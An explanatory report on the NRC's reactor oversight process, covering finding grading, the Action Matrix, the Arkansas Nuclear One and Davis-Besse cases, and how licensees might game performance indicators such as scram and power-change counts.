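The NRC's Inspector General, its internal auditor, found in 2016 that the agency did not know how much work grading findings took. The NRC had recorded about 13,000 staff hours for 2014, but this left out hours worked by branch chiefs and other managers. The agency's own review found that the time spent had increased since 2001 even though the number of findings had fallen. The target for grading a finding was then 90 days, but the NRC sometimes started counting only after most of the work was finished.

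By 2021 the target was 255 days from the date someone first identified the problem. This limit is longer but not necessarily looser, because it also covers the earlier work. The Waterford decision took 239 days from the generator's failure. The Summer decision took 414 days, 336 of them before Dominion received the preliminary color, so the licensee's objections were not the main cause of the delay. At the Columbia plant in Washington State, the preliminary and final White decisions on a radiation finding were 504 days apart, according to the dates in the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station* (2023). These cases are too few to show how often the NRC misses its target, but even 255 days is slow for a process whose results are supposed to feed a quarterly assessment.

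The auditors also found the more-than-minor questions unclear. Inspectors and managers told them the cornerstone objectives were so broad that someone could argue almost any deficiency affected one. Some inspectors relied on past experience to answer the questions, and deciding could take a very long time. Baker (2020), in *Status of Recommendations*, closed the recommendation to clarify the questions, but six years later King reported that the staff still considered them open to subjective interpretation. Training in 2015 had made inspectors more consistent, but the NRC gave it only once, and its effect faded as inspectors left. In 2026 the Commission approved a higher threshold.

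King considered the grading of Greater-than-Green findings more consistent because they receive more review. There is little evidence for this. In its assessment for 2015, the NRC said an independent auditor had verified every such finding, but when the Inspector General asked for records of these audits, managers could not produce any, and some could not confirm that the audits had taken place.

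The NRC also set a modest standard for consistency, requiring an auditor to conclude only that a color was "reasonably justifiable". Both Yellow and White might have met that standard at Summer. Under the agency's stricter guidance, different people should reach the same result from the same inputs and assumptions. Even a process that passed this test could give different colors to similar problems, because licensees and the NRC disagree most about the assumptions.

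### Violations and penalties

A finding doesn't have to involve a violation, since a licensee can fall short of its own standards without breaking a rule. A licensee can also break a rule without a performance deficiency, in which case the NRC documents the violation but gives it no color. The NRC grades some violations by severity level, in a separate system that doesn't use colors.

When a Green finding involves a violation, the NRC usually treats the violation as non-cited, as it did with both findings at Palisades. The licensee has 30 days to contest the violation or its grade. If a White or higher finding involves a violation, the NRC normally issues a formal notice. Dominion received one with its final White finding, according to the NRC's *2023 Reactor Actions* (2023). In 2025 the NRC sent one to the owner of Hope Creek in New Jersey for failing to deal promptly with water in a diesel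 generator's lubricating oil.

The main consequence of these violations is more inspection, and the NRC does not normally fine the licensee for them. After Summer received another White finding, for poor maintenance of its steam-driven emergency feedwater pump, the NRC sent inspectors in 2026 to check whether Dominion had found the causes and corrected them.

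## The Action Matrix and escalation of oversight

The NRC uses the Action Matrix to decide how closely to watch each plant, based on the colors of its indicators and findings. The matrix has five columns. A plant in Column 1 gets only the baseline inspection, and the NRC does not allow a plant to operate in Column 5. The staff check every plant's column each quarter and whenever they finalize or close a Greater-than-Green finding.

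### The five columns

The table below follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, the manual chapter that governs the matrix. An input is an indicator or finding that counts toward a plant's column. The strategic areas are reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards. The inspection sizes are examples from Arkansas Nuclear One, Entergy's two-reactor plant.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Supplemental inspection | Who meets the licensee | What the NRC expects of the licensee |
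|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green inputs | None | No special meeting | Fix problems through its corrective action program |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two White inputs in a strategic area | 95001 (one inspector for four days in 2018) | Branch chief or division director | Find and correct the causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow input, or three White inputs in a strategic area | 95002 (size depends on how many problems it covers) | Regional administrator | Also look for common causes, including a weak safety culture |
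| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One Red input, two Yellow inputs, two degraded cornerstones, or one that stays degraded | 95003 (27 inspectors and about 3,800 hours in 2016) | Executive director for operations | Carry out an improvement plan, have outsiders assess its safety culture, and meet with the Commission, normally within six months |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | A judgment by senior NRC managers | Inspections under the extended-shutdown process | Executive director and the Commission | Stay shut down and have outsiders assess its safety culture |

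Safety culture means, roughly, how far managers and workers put safety ahead of other goals.

A cornerstone is degraded if it has one Yellow input or at least three White inputs at the same time. If it stays degraded for more than five quarters in a row and the plant has another White input in any cornerstone, the plant moves to Column 4. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts entered Column 4 this way in 2015, according to the NRC's *Briefing on Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting* (2018).

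Before 2016, two White inputs were enough to degrade a cornerstone. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had documented a technical reason for treating two Whites as equal to one Yellow. The staff compared Whites with Yellows using risk models and past inspection reports, and concluded that three Whites were closer to one Yellow than two were.

Simple arithmetic partly supports the change. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the White range for equipment findings is an increase in core damage frequency of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Two such findings add up to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and three to about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, just short of the Yellow threshold of 10⁻⁵. But the NRC counts colors in the matrix and does not add up the risks, so two White findings of 9 × 10⁻⁶ each would leave the plant in Column 2 even though their total exceeds the Yellow threshold. Six White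 inputs would also leave it in Column 2 if they were spread evenly over the three strategic areas.

The staff originally defined Red as unacceptable performance, but a plant with one Red input goes only to Column 4, where it is allowed to keep running.

Senior NRC managers still meet every year to discuss plants in Columns 4 and 5, plants in extended shutdown, and plants that have spent more than three years in Column 3. They review whether the NRC has responded properly to plants that the matrix has already placed, whereas under the watch list they chose the plants. The executive director reports the results to the Commission.

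### What the inspectors look for

All three supplemental inspections test whether the licensee understands its own problem. They differ in how much the NRC relies on the licensee's analysis.

In a 95001 inspection, the inspector mainly reviews that analysis. The licensee has to show that it has found the causes of the problem, looked for the same fault and the same causes elsewhere, corrected what it could, and planned the remaining work.

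Arkansas Nuclear One failed this inspection once. In September 2016, an emergency generator at its Unit 2 reactor broke down during a 24-hour test because a bearing had too little oil. Poor work instructions had led to an incorrect mark for the minimum oil level, and the NRC graded the finding White. According to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2* (2018), inspectors concluded in October 2017 that Entergy had not explained why its planners overlooked the risk of the work and had checked too few other machines and work instructions for similar faults.

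The NRC kept the finding open, and Entergy repeated its analysis. This time Entergy found that planners often thought of risk as the chance of a failure, without considering its consequences. They had treated repairing a small leak in an oil gauge as a simple job, although a mistake could disable the generator. Entergy also extended its checks to lubricated safety equipment at both reactors. In March 2018 an inspector spent four days at the plant and found the new analysis adequate.

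In a 95002 inspection, the NRC also checks for itself how far the problem extends. The licensee must analyze its problems both individually and together, and consider whether its safety culture contributed to them. If inspectors find a cultural weakness that the licensee missed, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment. The regional administrator normally discusses the results with the licensee at a public meeting.

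In a 95003 inspection, inspectors assess whether the plant can safely keep running, how far its problems extend across the organization, and whether its programs for finding and fixing them work. They examine design, maintenance, procedures, training and emergency planning, and independently assess the safety culture. The NRC can do some of this work before the licensee finishes its analysis, so managers do not have to wait months to decide whether the plant should stay open.

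Passing a 95001 or 95002 inspection closes the inputs it covered. To leave Column 4, a licensee must pass a 95003 inspection and also complete the improvements it has promised. The NRC records these in a confirmatory action letter and inspects the results. According to NRC guidance, real improvement at such a plant usually takes longer than several quarters.

### How long an input counts

A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors present it to the licensee at the end of their inspection, even if the NRC decides its color months later. The NRC may therefore have to revise a plant's column for an earlier quarter. For example, a plant has two White inputs in January and closes one in February, and inspectors present a third problem in March. If the NRC grades that problem White in June, all three inputs count together for the first quarter, and the plant moves to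 Column 3 and needs a 95002 inspection. A licensee therefore gains nothing in the matrix by prolonging a dispute over a finding's color, and a finding under appeal continues to count.

Until 2023, every Greater-than-Green finding counted for at least four quarters, which gave separate problems time to accumulate and reveal a wider decline. The Commission then agreed to let a finding expire as soon as the licensee passes the supplemental inspection, to encourage licensees to prepare for it quickly. The drawback is that separate findings are now less likely to count together. If a plant has one White finding in the first quarter and two more in the same cornerstone in the fourth, the old rule would put it in Column 3. Under the new rule, it stays in Column 2 if it has already passed the inspection for the first finding.

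The 2023 decision tightened the treatment of indicators. An indicator can return to Green because old events drop out of the calculation. Previously, the plant stayed in its column until it passed the inspection, but the indicator no longer counted alongside other inputs. Now the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same color, which counts until the licensee passes.

Two exceptions in the matrix keep the NRC from responding too harshly to some problems. If one failure causes both a White indicator and a White finding, the NRC normally counts it only once. The NRC can also choose not to add an old design error to the other inputs if the licensee found it through a voluntary search and promptly corrected it, routine checks were unlikely to catch it, and it does not reflect a current weakness. Inspectors still review the correction. The second exception partly addresses the Commission's earlier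 concern about discouraging voluntary searches.

### Legal powers

The matrix is internal guidance and gives the NRC no new legal powers. The agency acts under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, its regulations and each plant's license.

In Columns 2 and 3, the matrix requires only supplemental inspection, although a licensee may separately receive a notice of violation. In Column 4, the NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has agreed to do. It can also issue an order, or demand written information to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the license. These stronger steps are optional, but the regional office must consider them when important new information arrives.

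If the NRC decides that a plant belongs in Column 5, it orders the plant to shut down. The staff tried to write objective criteria for this column but found none they could rely on, so placing a plant there remains a "subjective decision by senior Agency management". The guidance gives three examples of grounds for it: several serious violations, loss of confidence that the plant matches its design, and repeated failure by managers to correct significant problems. The NRC expects a plant to pass through Column 4 and a 95003 inspection first, though it does not require this.

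The license can force a much faster shutdown. After the generator failure in September 2016, Entergy shut down Unit 2 to comply with the technical specifications in the unit's license, five months before the NRC finalized the White finding.

Publicity adds to the pressure on a licensee, except in security matters. To restore some of that pressure, the NRC notifies the state governor when a security problem moves a plant to Column 2. From Column 3 on, it also notifies Congress and the Department of Homeland Security.

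### Plants in extended shutdown

The NRC has a separate process, known by its manual chapter number, 0350, for plants that are shut down because of serious performance problems or a major event. Many of the usual indicators mean little when a reactor is not running, and the NRC mainly has to decide whether it is ready to restart.

To enter the 0350 process, a plant must be in Column 4 or 5 or have had a significant operational event. It must also be shut down, or its licensee must have promised to shut it down, and a regulatory hold, such as an order, must be in place. If a plant meets these conditions, NRC managers decide whether to use the process. A licensee that shuts down its plant voluntarily may therefore stay in Column 4, move to the 0350 process without a judgment that its performance is unacceptable, or receive a shutdown order and enter the process from Column 5.

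An oversight panel takes over from the normal assessments. It holds regular public meetings, and inspectors work through a checklist of what the licensee must do before restarting. Every quarter, managers consider whether the plant belongs in Column 5. When the licensee has met the conditions, the regional administrator authorizes the restart, sometimes with approval from the executive director or the Commission. The panel keeps watching the plant after it restarts and decides when to return it to the matrix. For up to two years after that, the region may give the plant more attention than its column requires.

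The NRC uses different guidance for long shutdowns that have nothing to do with performance.

### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2018

On March 31, 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One were lifting the stator, the 525-ton stationary part of the main generator, out of the Unit 1 turbine building. The temporary lifting rig collapsed and the stator fell about 30 feet. The accident killed one person and injured eight.

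Unit 1 was shut down for maintenance, but it lost outside power for six days and depended on its emergency generators. Unit 2 was at full power and scrammed when the impact tripped one of its coolant pumps. Water from a broken fire main caused an electrical fault that cut off part of Unit 2's outside power. The water also leaked past worn seals into Unit 1's auxiliary building and reached a room containing a pump that removes leftover heat from the reactor. This leak exposed a second problem, the poor condition of the plant's flood barriers.

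According to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2016), the agency first proposed a Red finding for Unit 1 and a Yellow one for Unit 2 over the dropped stator. On June 23, 2014, it made both findings Yellow, which was enough to put each unit in Column 3. A Red finding would have put Unit 1 directly in Column 4. Unit 2's scram indicator was also White in the second and third quarters of 2014. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015) reported that inspectors spent 9,100 hours on the plant that year.

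On January 22, 2015, the NRC finalized Yellow findings for the flood barriers at both units. Each reactor now had Yellow findings in two cornerstones, initiating events and mitigating systems. The NRC moved both reactors to Column 4 on March 4, 41 days after finalizing the flood barrier findings but 23 months after the accident. In May, an NRC official told residents that the plant would need at least two years to leave Column 4.

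Entergy then spent months analyzing its problems. A small group of inspectors observed a maintenance outage in the fall of 2015, and on January 15, 2016, Entergy declared itself ready for the main inspection. The NRC (2016) planned to use 25 inspectors and about 3,600 hours, but 27 inspectors from all four regions and headquarters spent about 3,800 hours on direct inspection, according to Dricks (2016). They were on site from January 25 to February 26. The team carried out the 95001 and 95002 inspections at the same time, because the NRC had not yet done them for the earlier inputs. The White scram indicator had returned to Green more than a year before.

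Entergy dated the plant's decline to 2007, and the inspectors agreed. In that year and again in 2013, the company cut staff across its plants without allowing for the extra work of running two reactors of different designs at Arkansas. Between 2012 and 2014, experienced workers left in greater numbers than expected. The plant did less preventive maintenance, the repair backlog grew, and managers increasingly used calculations to justify continuing to use worn equipment. Workers were willing to raise safety concerns but doubted that management would deal with routine problems.

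The inspectors also found faults that nobody had identified before. Under the procedures for some emergency pumps at Unit 2, having no cooling water flow to the seals and bearings would have been acceptable, although the design required 20 gallons a minute. Entergy had last updated its main risk models in 2008 and 2009, despite its own rule to update them every four years. The outdated models affected daily maintenance decisions and the accuracy of performance indicators.

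The team reported 16 findings, all Green, and concluded that Entergy was operating the plant safely. Green findings could not have changed the plant's column, so without the Yellow findings the NRC would have had no automatic reason to send the team.

The team made Entergy do considerably more work on its recovery plan. When the inspection began, the plan had no goals or adequate measures of success, and Entergy had not analyzed the causes of its weak safety culture. Entergy added 14 detailed action plans. In June 2016, the NRC (2016) issued its confirmatory action letter, which covered subjects including maintenance, staffing, oversight of contractors, the corrective action program and safety culture. Inspectors returned about every three months to check the work, and the regional office set up a branch to oversee the plant.

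The generator failed during this recovery. By June 2018 the NRC had verified all the promised actions, closed the letter and returned both reactors to Column 1. The plant had spent about three years in Column 4, and more than five years had passed since the accident.

### Automatic response and discretion

The main argument for an automatic response is that managers given a choice tend to wait, as NRC managers did for seven years at Salem. At Arkansas, Entergy's improvement plans could not keep the plant out of Column 4 once the colors were final, and mattered only later, when the NRC decided whether the plant could leave.

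Fixed rules also make the agency's reaction easier to predict, which licensees and GAO had both wanted. They reduce the pressure on managers over how to respond, but much of the argument shifts to which color to assign. The change from Red to Yellow for Unit 1 delayed its move to Column 4 by eight months. Investigating and grading took up most of the 23 months between the accident and Column 4, so the whole process was slow even though the response was automatic.

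The Action Matrix does not count Green findings. It also leaves out deliberate violations and violations that obstruct the NRC's work, unless these involve a separate deficiency that receives a color. The NRC staff acknowledge that enough of these violations might justify departing from the matrix.

The NRC calls a departure from the Action Matrix a deviation. The regional office proposes it in a memorandum, the executive director must approve it, and the NRC informs the Commission and publishes the reasons. A deviation can increase or reduce the NRC's response, but it cannot change the plant's column, so the public can still see what response the inputs would normally lead to. Since 2004, the staff have also had to consider whether each deviation reveals a fault in the guidance.

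Formal deviations account for only part of the NRC's discretion. The agency carried out extra inspections at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where a chemical reaction was damaging the concrete. It did not treat them as a deviation because the problem was technical and did not come from the licensee's performance. Inspectors can also widen a supplemental inspection if the licensee is not doing what its column requires. After a plant leaves Column 4, the region can add up to 200 hours of follow-up inspection over two years. None of this counts as a deviation, so few deviations would not prove that the NRC follows the matrix mechanically.

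The agency can also change the rules themselves. In 2014 the staff extended the time that a cornerstone could stay degraded before the plant moved to Column 4, from more than four quarters to more than five. This gave more flexibility to the regions, which had found it hard to finish their inspections in time. The staff decided that the change did not need the Commission's approval. The change applied to every plant equally, but it made Column 4 harder to reach for reasons unrelated to risk. A deviation for a single plant would have required the executive director's signature and a published explanation.

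## Davis-Besse in 2002 and the changes that followed

In early 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was in Column 1 of the Action Matrix, with only Green indicators and findings. That March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of its reactor vessel. The plant's loss of feedwater in 1985 had led to the senior management meetings. Its licensee was now the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company.

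### The hole in the vessel head

The lid, called the vessel head, was made of carbon steel more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through it and held the rods that control the chain reaction. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons. The acid can corrode carbon steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lined the inside of the head. Water that leaked through a cracked nozzle could get past this lining.

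Escaping water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals that do little harm. If the water stays liquid, the acid becomes concentrated, and tests had shown that it could then corrode steel by up to four inches a year.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes the discovery. FirstEnergy had shut the reactor down for refueling and was repairing a cracked nozzle when the nozzle tipped to one side. The more than six inches of steel around it should have held it upright. On March 5 workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches next to the nozzle that went all the way through the carbon steel. Only the lining had been holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. According to a separate GAO investigation published in 2004, the lining was three-sixteenths of an inch thick and had bulged and begun to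 crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole and depended on the emergency pumps to cool the fuel.

### Four years of warning signs

NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. Until mid-1998, the plant's leakage from unknown sources was at most about 0.06 gallons per minute. It then rose to as much as 0.8. Most of this came from a faulty relief valve, which FirstEnergy repaired in 1999, but the rate then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons per minute, still above its old level.

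Boric acid also spread through the containment building. Workers seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters normally lasted a month, but by May 1999 they clogged so often that workers were replacing one every day. That November, a laboratory found iron oxide in the filters, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors mentioned these problems in their reports that year but called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

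FirstEnergy mostly dealt with the symptoms. It moved the points where the monitors sampled the air, brought in portable air filters and later bypassed part of the monitoring system. It had also put off a modification that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. Without it, workers had to inspect and clean the head through five-by-seven-inch openings. During the refueling outage in spring 2000, they found rust-colored boric acid on the head but did not remove all of it before the reactor restarted.

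In 1993, the NRC and the industry had considered whether a leaking nozzle could lead to extensive corrosion of a vessel head. They decided this was unlikely because licensees would notice the boric acid first. At Davis-Besse, the licensee noticed the acid but blamed it on leaking joints above the head.

### What the indicators showed

According to GAO, Davis-Besse received only Green results under the new process until workers discovered the corrosion. Lochbaum writes that the plant still had only Green results for the first quarter of 2002, which made it look like the best reactor in the Midwest. In *Rapid Regulator Response*, Lochbaum (2016) recounts that the NRC announced in April that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performers. On the same day, the NRC reported that the corrosion had compromised safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island.

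| Indicators in use in early 2002 | Why the corrosion did not change them |
|---|---|
| Scrams and unplanned power changes | The leak did not disturb the running of the reactor |
| Safety system unavailability and failures | The vessel head was not one of the systems they covered |
| Radioactivity of the cooling water | It shows damage to the fuel rods, not to the vessel |
| Leakage of cooling water | The leak was far below the threshold |
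| Emergency preparedness | They measured drills, participation and sirens |
| Radiation safety | They counted lapses in protecting workers and releases from the plant |
| Security | They measured how well security equipment and programs worked |

Leakage was the only relevant indicator. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons per minute, or 36 gallons a day. The plant's license allowed one gallon per minute of unidentified leakage, and the indicator would have turned White above half that rate. The leak that destroyed the steel was about a twentieth of the White threshold.

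The NRC task force noted that if the process had existed in 1999, the indicator would have been White when leakage reached 0.8 gallons per minute that year. A supplemental inspection would have followed, but the inspectors might well have looked no further than the relief valve, because it accounted for most of the leakage. The task force assumed that the indicator counted unidentified leakage, but the current version does not.

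Comparing the plant with its own past would have been more informative. After the valve repair, unidentified leakage was still at least two and a half times its earlier level. The comparison would have needed data over a long period, because daily estimates of leakage are so imprecise that they can even be negative. The task force suggested a new indicator for the number, duration and rate of leaks that a licensee had found but not fixed, but the current set does not include one.

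### Why inspectors did not follow the signs

The NRC had designed the baseline inspection to cover what the indicators missed. According to the task force, inspectors needed to connect three facts to identify the leaking nozzles: water had been leaking for years without explanation, steel was corroding somewhere, and workers had found large deposits on the vessel head at three successive inspections. The resident inspectors knew most or all of this by spring 2000. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits at the start of that year's outage, but did not follow them up or tell his supervisor. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown another resident inspector photographs of the rusty deposits. That inspector told GAO that he did not recall the photographs and would not have considered them significant.

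Some features of the new process made the signs easier to miss. It kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so the leakage, clogged filters and rust that inspectors had described in 1999 no longer appeared. One resident inspector thought the new program did not cover clogged filters or the vessel head. The task force disagreed, but found that the new inspection procedure left out an earlier instruction to watch for boric acid during walks through the plant. The NRC also had a separate procedure for inspecting licensees' boric acid programs, but canceled it in September 2001 because inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years.

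An inspection of the plant's corrective action program in February 2001 was another missed opportunity. The team chose which problems to examine from a list of one-line summaries. It passed over the deposits on the head because the summary mentioned only boric acid leaking from "weep holes", although the full entry described the type, amount and location of the acid. The team concluded that the plant was identifying and resolving its problems properly.

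Davis-Besse's good reputation also reduced the attention it got. The regional office was busy with troubled plants elsewhere and had unfilled inspector positions. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) that fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which seemed to confirm that the plant needed little inspection. The task force's account of staffing supports this argument. The Union also claimed that the region gave the plant good grades because it could not handle another problem plant, but it inferred this from the shortage of inspectors, and the evidence is much weaker.

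The older methods had done no better. Davis-Besse's last SALP ratings, in January 1997, were high, and the interim reviews that followed mentioned leakage only once. About half of the four years of corrosion occurred before the new process began.

### The postponed shutdown

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could make a nozzle break off and leave a hole in the vessel head. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown, scheduled for March 31, 2002.

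The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown in such a case, so the staff used its guidance on license amendments, which contained five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse did not meet four of them. The six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked, leaking nozzles, and leakage of this kind is illegal in any amount. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but decided it needed more direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse itself. GAO pointed out that the NRC could get this proof only by shutting down the reactor and inspecting it.

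In late November, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but later learned that the operator would also have other duties. The NRC accepted the offer and dropped the order.

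The staff had also estimated the risk. They put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a loss of coolant at 0.02 per year, and the chance that core damage would follow at 0.0027:

0.02 per year × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year

An inspection finding with this result would be rated Yellow. In its written assessment, the NRC estimated that the seven-week delay added about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the chance of core damage, although seven weeks' share of the annual figure is closer to 7 × 10⁻⁶. Both numbers are at least ten times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that NRC guidance suggested for relaxing technical specifications. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. They also thought it was so uncertain that its value was questionable.

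Long, an NRC employee who attended the decision meeting, wrote to the Commission that the managers had voted against the order and the review staff had voted for it. Everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to break off before February 16, but Long objected to treating this as agreement that there was no significant safety concern.

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Commission rejected this conclusion. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) wrote that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could not settle the dispute, because the NRC had not kept records of its key meetings and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons.

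The delay used up some of the vessel head's remaining margin, but it did not cause the hole. The staff who argued over the order were worried about cracked nozzles, not corrosion. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months after February 16. FirstEnergy's original plan would have used about six weeks of that time.

### The later estimate and the Red finding

In 2003 the NRC graded FirstEnergy's failure to control the corrosion Red. In 2004 its accident sequence precursor program estimated the added chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about 6 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 170. This was 60 times the Red threshold and about 110 times the annual figure from the shutdown debate. The estimate exceeded the earlier figure partly because of other faults discovered during the shutdown. Debris could have clogged the system that recirculates cooling water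 after a leak, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have failed.

In 2002 the NRC increased its oversight of Davis-Besse before assigning a color, placing the plant under the 0350 process for extended shutdowns. Its rules at the time required a significant finding first. The task force agreed with the decision and recommended changing the rule. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, after FirstEnergy had replaced the vessel head and the plant's management. The shutdown and repairs had cost the company about $640 million.

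### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

GAO criticized the NRC for relying too much on licensees. NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft lacked balance and that the agency has to depend on licensees for complete and accurate information. FirstEnergy had not provided such information. Its work orders and later reports incorrectly indicated that workers had cleaned the whole vessel head in 2000.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, the company also agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running past December 2001. Juries later convicted two former employees.

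These false statements help explain the decision to delay the shutdown, but they do not explain the Green indicators, which would have been Green even with accurate data. They also do not fully excuse the inspectors, who had seen the leakage figures, the clogged filters and the rust themselves.

### Changes to inspection

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. From February 2003 the NRC required licensees to examine their vessel heads more thoroughly. It also trained inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion and told them to review all of a licensee's problem reports and look for problems that had recurred over the previous five years. GAO expected the new work to add at least 200 inspection hours per reactor each year, and warned that the NRC would need more inspectors or have to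 reduce other inspections.

The NRC indefinitely postponed one of the harder tasks, a study of how to estimate the risk from passive parts such as vessel heads, which work without moving or switching on. It also rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, because it considered its existing guidance sufficient.

### Safety culture and cross-cutting issues

GAO also wanted the NRC to assess safety culture. FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety for years, and neither the indicators nor the inspections measured safety culture directly. In 1998 the Commission had chosen to infer the quality of management from the plant's performance and turned down several ways of assessing it directly. The NRC at first rejected GAO's recommendation, arguing that such assessments would amount to managing the plants. Its own advisory committee on reactor safeguards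 favored assessing safety culture, and several other countries, including Finland and Canada, already did so.

Later in 2004 the Commission told the staff to give safety culture more weight within the existing process. The staff did this through the cross-cutting issues they already tracked in three areas: human performance, the identification and resolution of problems, and employees' freedom to raise safety concerns. Since July 2006, inspectors have divided these areas into specific aspects of safety culture, such as following procedures or making cautious decisions. When they write up a finding, they decide which aspect, if any, contributed most to it, leaving out old causes that do not reflect how the plant works now.

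Under the 2006 rules, NRC staff looked for four or more findings in twelve months that shared the same aspect of human performance or problem resolution. They judged whether the licensee had recognized the pattern and was doing enough about it. If not, they declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue" in the plant's public assessment letter and checked the licensee's progress in later inspections. If the same issue appeared in three letters in a row, the NRC could ask the licensee to have its safety culture assessed. The NRC later raised the threshold from four findings to six.

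A cross-cutting issue mainly brings publicity and puts pressure on the licensee to act. It does not change the plant's column in the Action Matrix. But Green findings count toward a cross-cutting issue, so it gives some weight to repeated small faults that the matrix leaves out.

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives had asked GAO to review the oversight process, partly because of Davis-Besse. Some industry officials told GAO in 2006 that the changes would make oversight too subjective. Diaz had raised the same objection in 2000. The count of findings is objective, but inspectors must judge which aspect caused each one. If a worker skips a step in a procedure, one inspector might blame the worker's carelessness and another the supervisor's failure to check. Under the 2006 rules, the staff also judged the licensee's response.

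Counting findings can also make a plant look worse simply because it received more inspection, as the staff's 1998 scoring plan could. Suppose a plant has no common weakness and each finding is equally likely to have any of 20 causes. The chance that at least four findings in a year share a cause is about 4 percent if there are 12 findings and about 50 percent if there are 24. Leaving room for judgment about the pattern helps with this problem, but the industry disliked that approach.

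The 2006 method probably would not have exposed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The NRC made many Green findings there after April 2000, and some might have shared a cause such as poor problem-solving. But none concerned leakage or boric acid, so the method would not have counted the clearest signs of the plant's weak safety culture.

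## Gaming of the indicators and the NRC's countermeasures

Licensees report the performance indicators that the NRC uses to help decide how closely to inspect them, so they have a motive to make the indicators look good. A licensee could report false data, choose the most favorable reading of an unclear definition, or run its plant differently to improve an indicator. NRC records show many disputes over definitions and some inaccurate data. There is much less evidence that the indicators have led anyone to run a reactor less safely, although some in the industry feared this from the start.

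### Manual scrams

Just before the program began, some industry representatives worried that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor. Senior NRC and industry managers discussed this on March 28, 2000, and the industry proposed replacing both scram indicators with ones that counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns". The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defined these as shutdowns completed within 15 minutes, by any method, in response to abnormal conditions.

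A manual scram takes seconds, so it would normally still have counted. The change was mainly meant to address a concern among some in the industry that naming manual scrams in an indicator could make managers and operators see them as something to avoid.

The NRC tested the proposal for six months from October 2000 at 21 reactors whose licensees had volunteered. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that these licensees counted the same eight scrams under the old and new definitions. But the staff also reviewed the industry's reports of 92 scrams in 2000 and found 13 that licensees would probably have left out under the new definition. A simple clarification would have captured six of these, but the NRC and the industry could not find a simple wording that captured the other seven.

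The review is stronger evidence than the match in the pilot, because even if the new definition missed 14 percent of scrams, it would have about a 30 percent chance of missing none of eight.

In March 2002 the NRC announced it would keep the existing scram indicator. It had concluded that the replacements would not reduce the temptation to delay a scram and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. The 15-minute limit, for example, could have rewarded a crew for shutting down more slowly.

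The pilot compared counts, so it could not show whether operators hesitate. Neither of the NRC's notices cites a case in which one did. The incentive to wait is also limited, because waiting improves the number only if the crew solves the problem in time. A crew that waits too long will usually get an automatic scram, which counts the same. It is still bad to encourage crews to take that risk, but excluding manual scrams would have created another loophole, since a crew facing an unavoidable automatic scram could have kept it out of the count by scramming the reactor manually a moment earlier.

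### Waiting 72 hours

The indicator for unplanned power changes gives licensees a clearer reason to wait, because a power reduction of more than 20 percent counts only if it begins within 72 hours of the discovery of a problem. The 72-hour limit is meant to separate orderly repairs from sudden disruptions. The guideline bases it on the time typically needed to assess a problem and to prepare and approve the repair.

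But suppose a crew finds a leak on Monday morning and could be ready to reduce power on Wednesday. If it waits until Thursday morning, the reduction does not count. The delay may be harmless, or the leak may get worse. The technical specifications limit how long a licensee can wait to repair important safety equipment, but they do not cover every leaking pipe. The reward for waiting is usually small, since the indicator turns White only after more than six such changes in about a year of operation.

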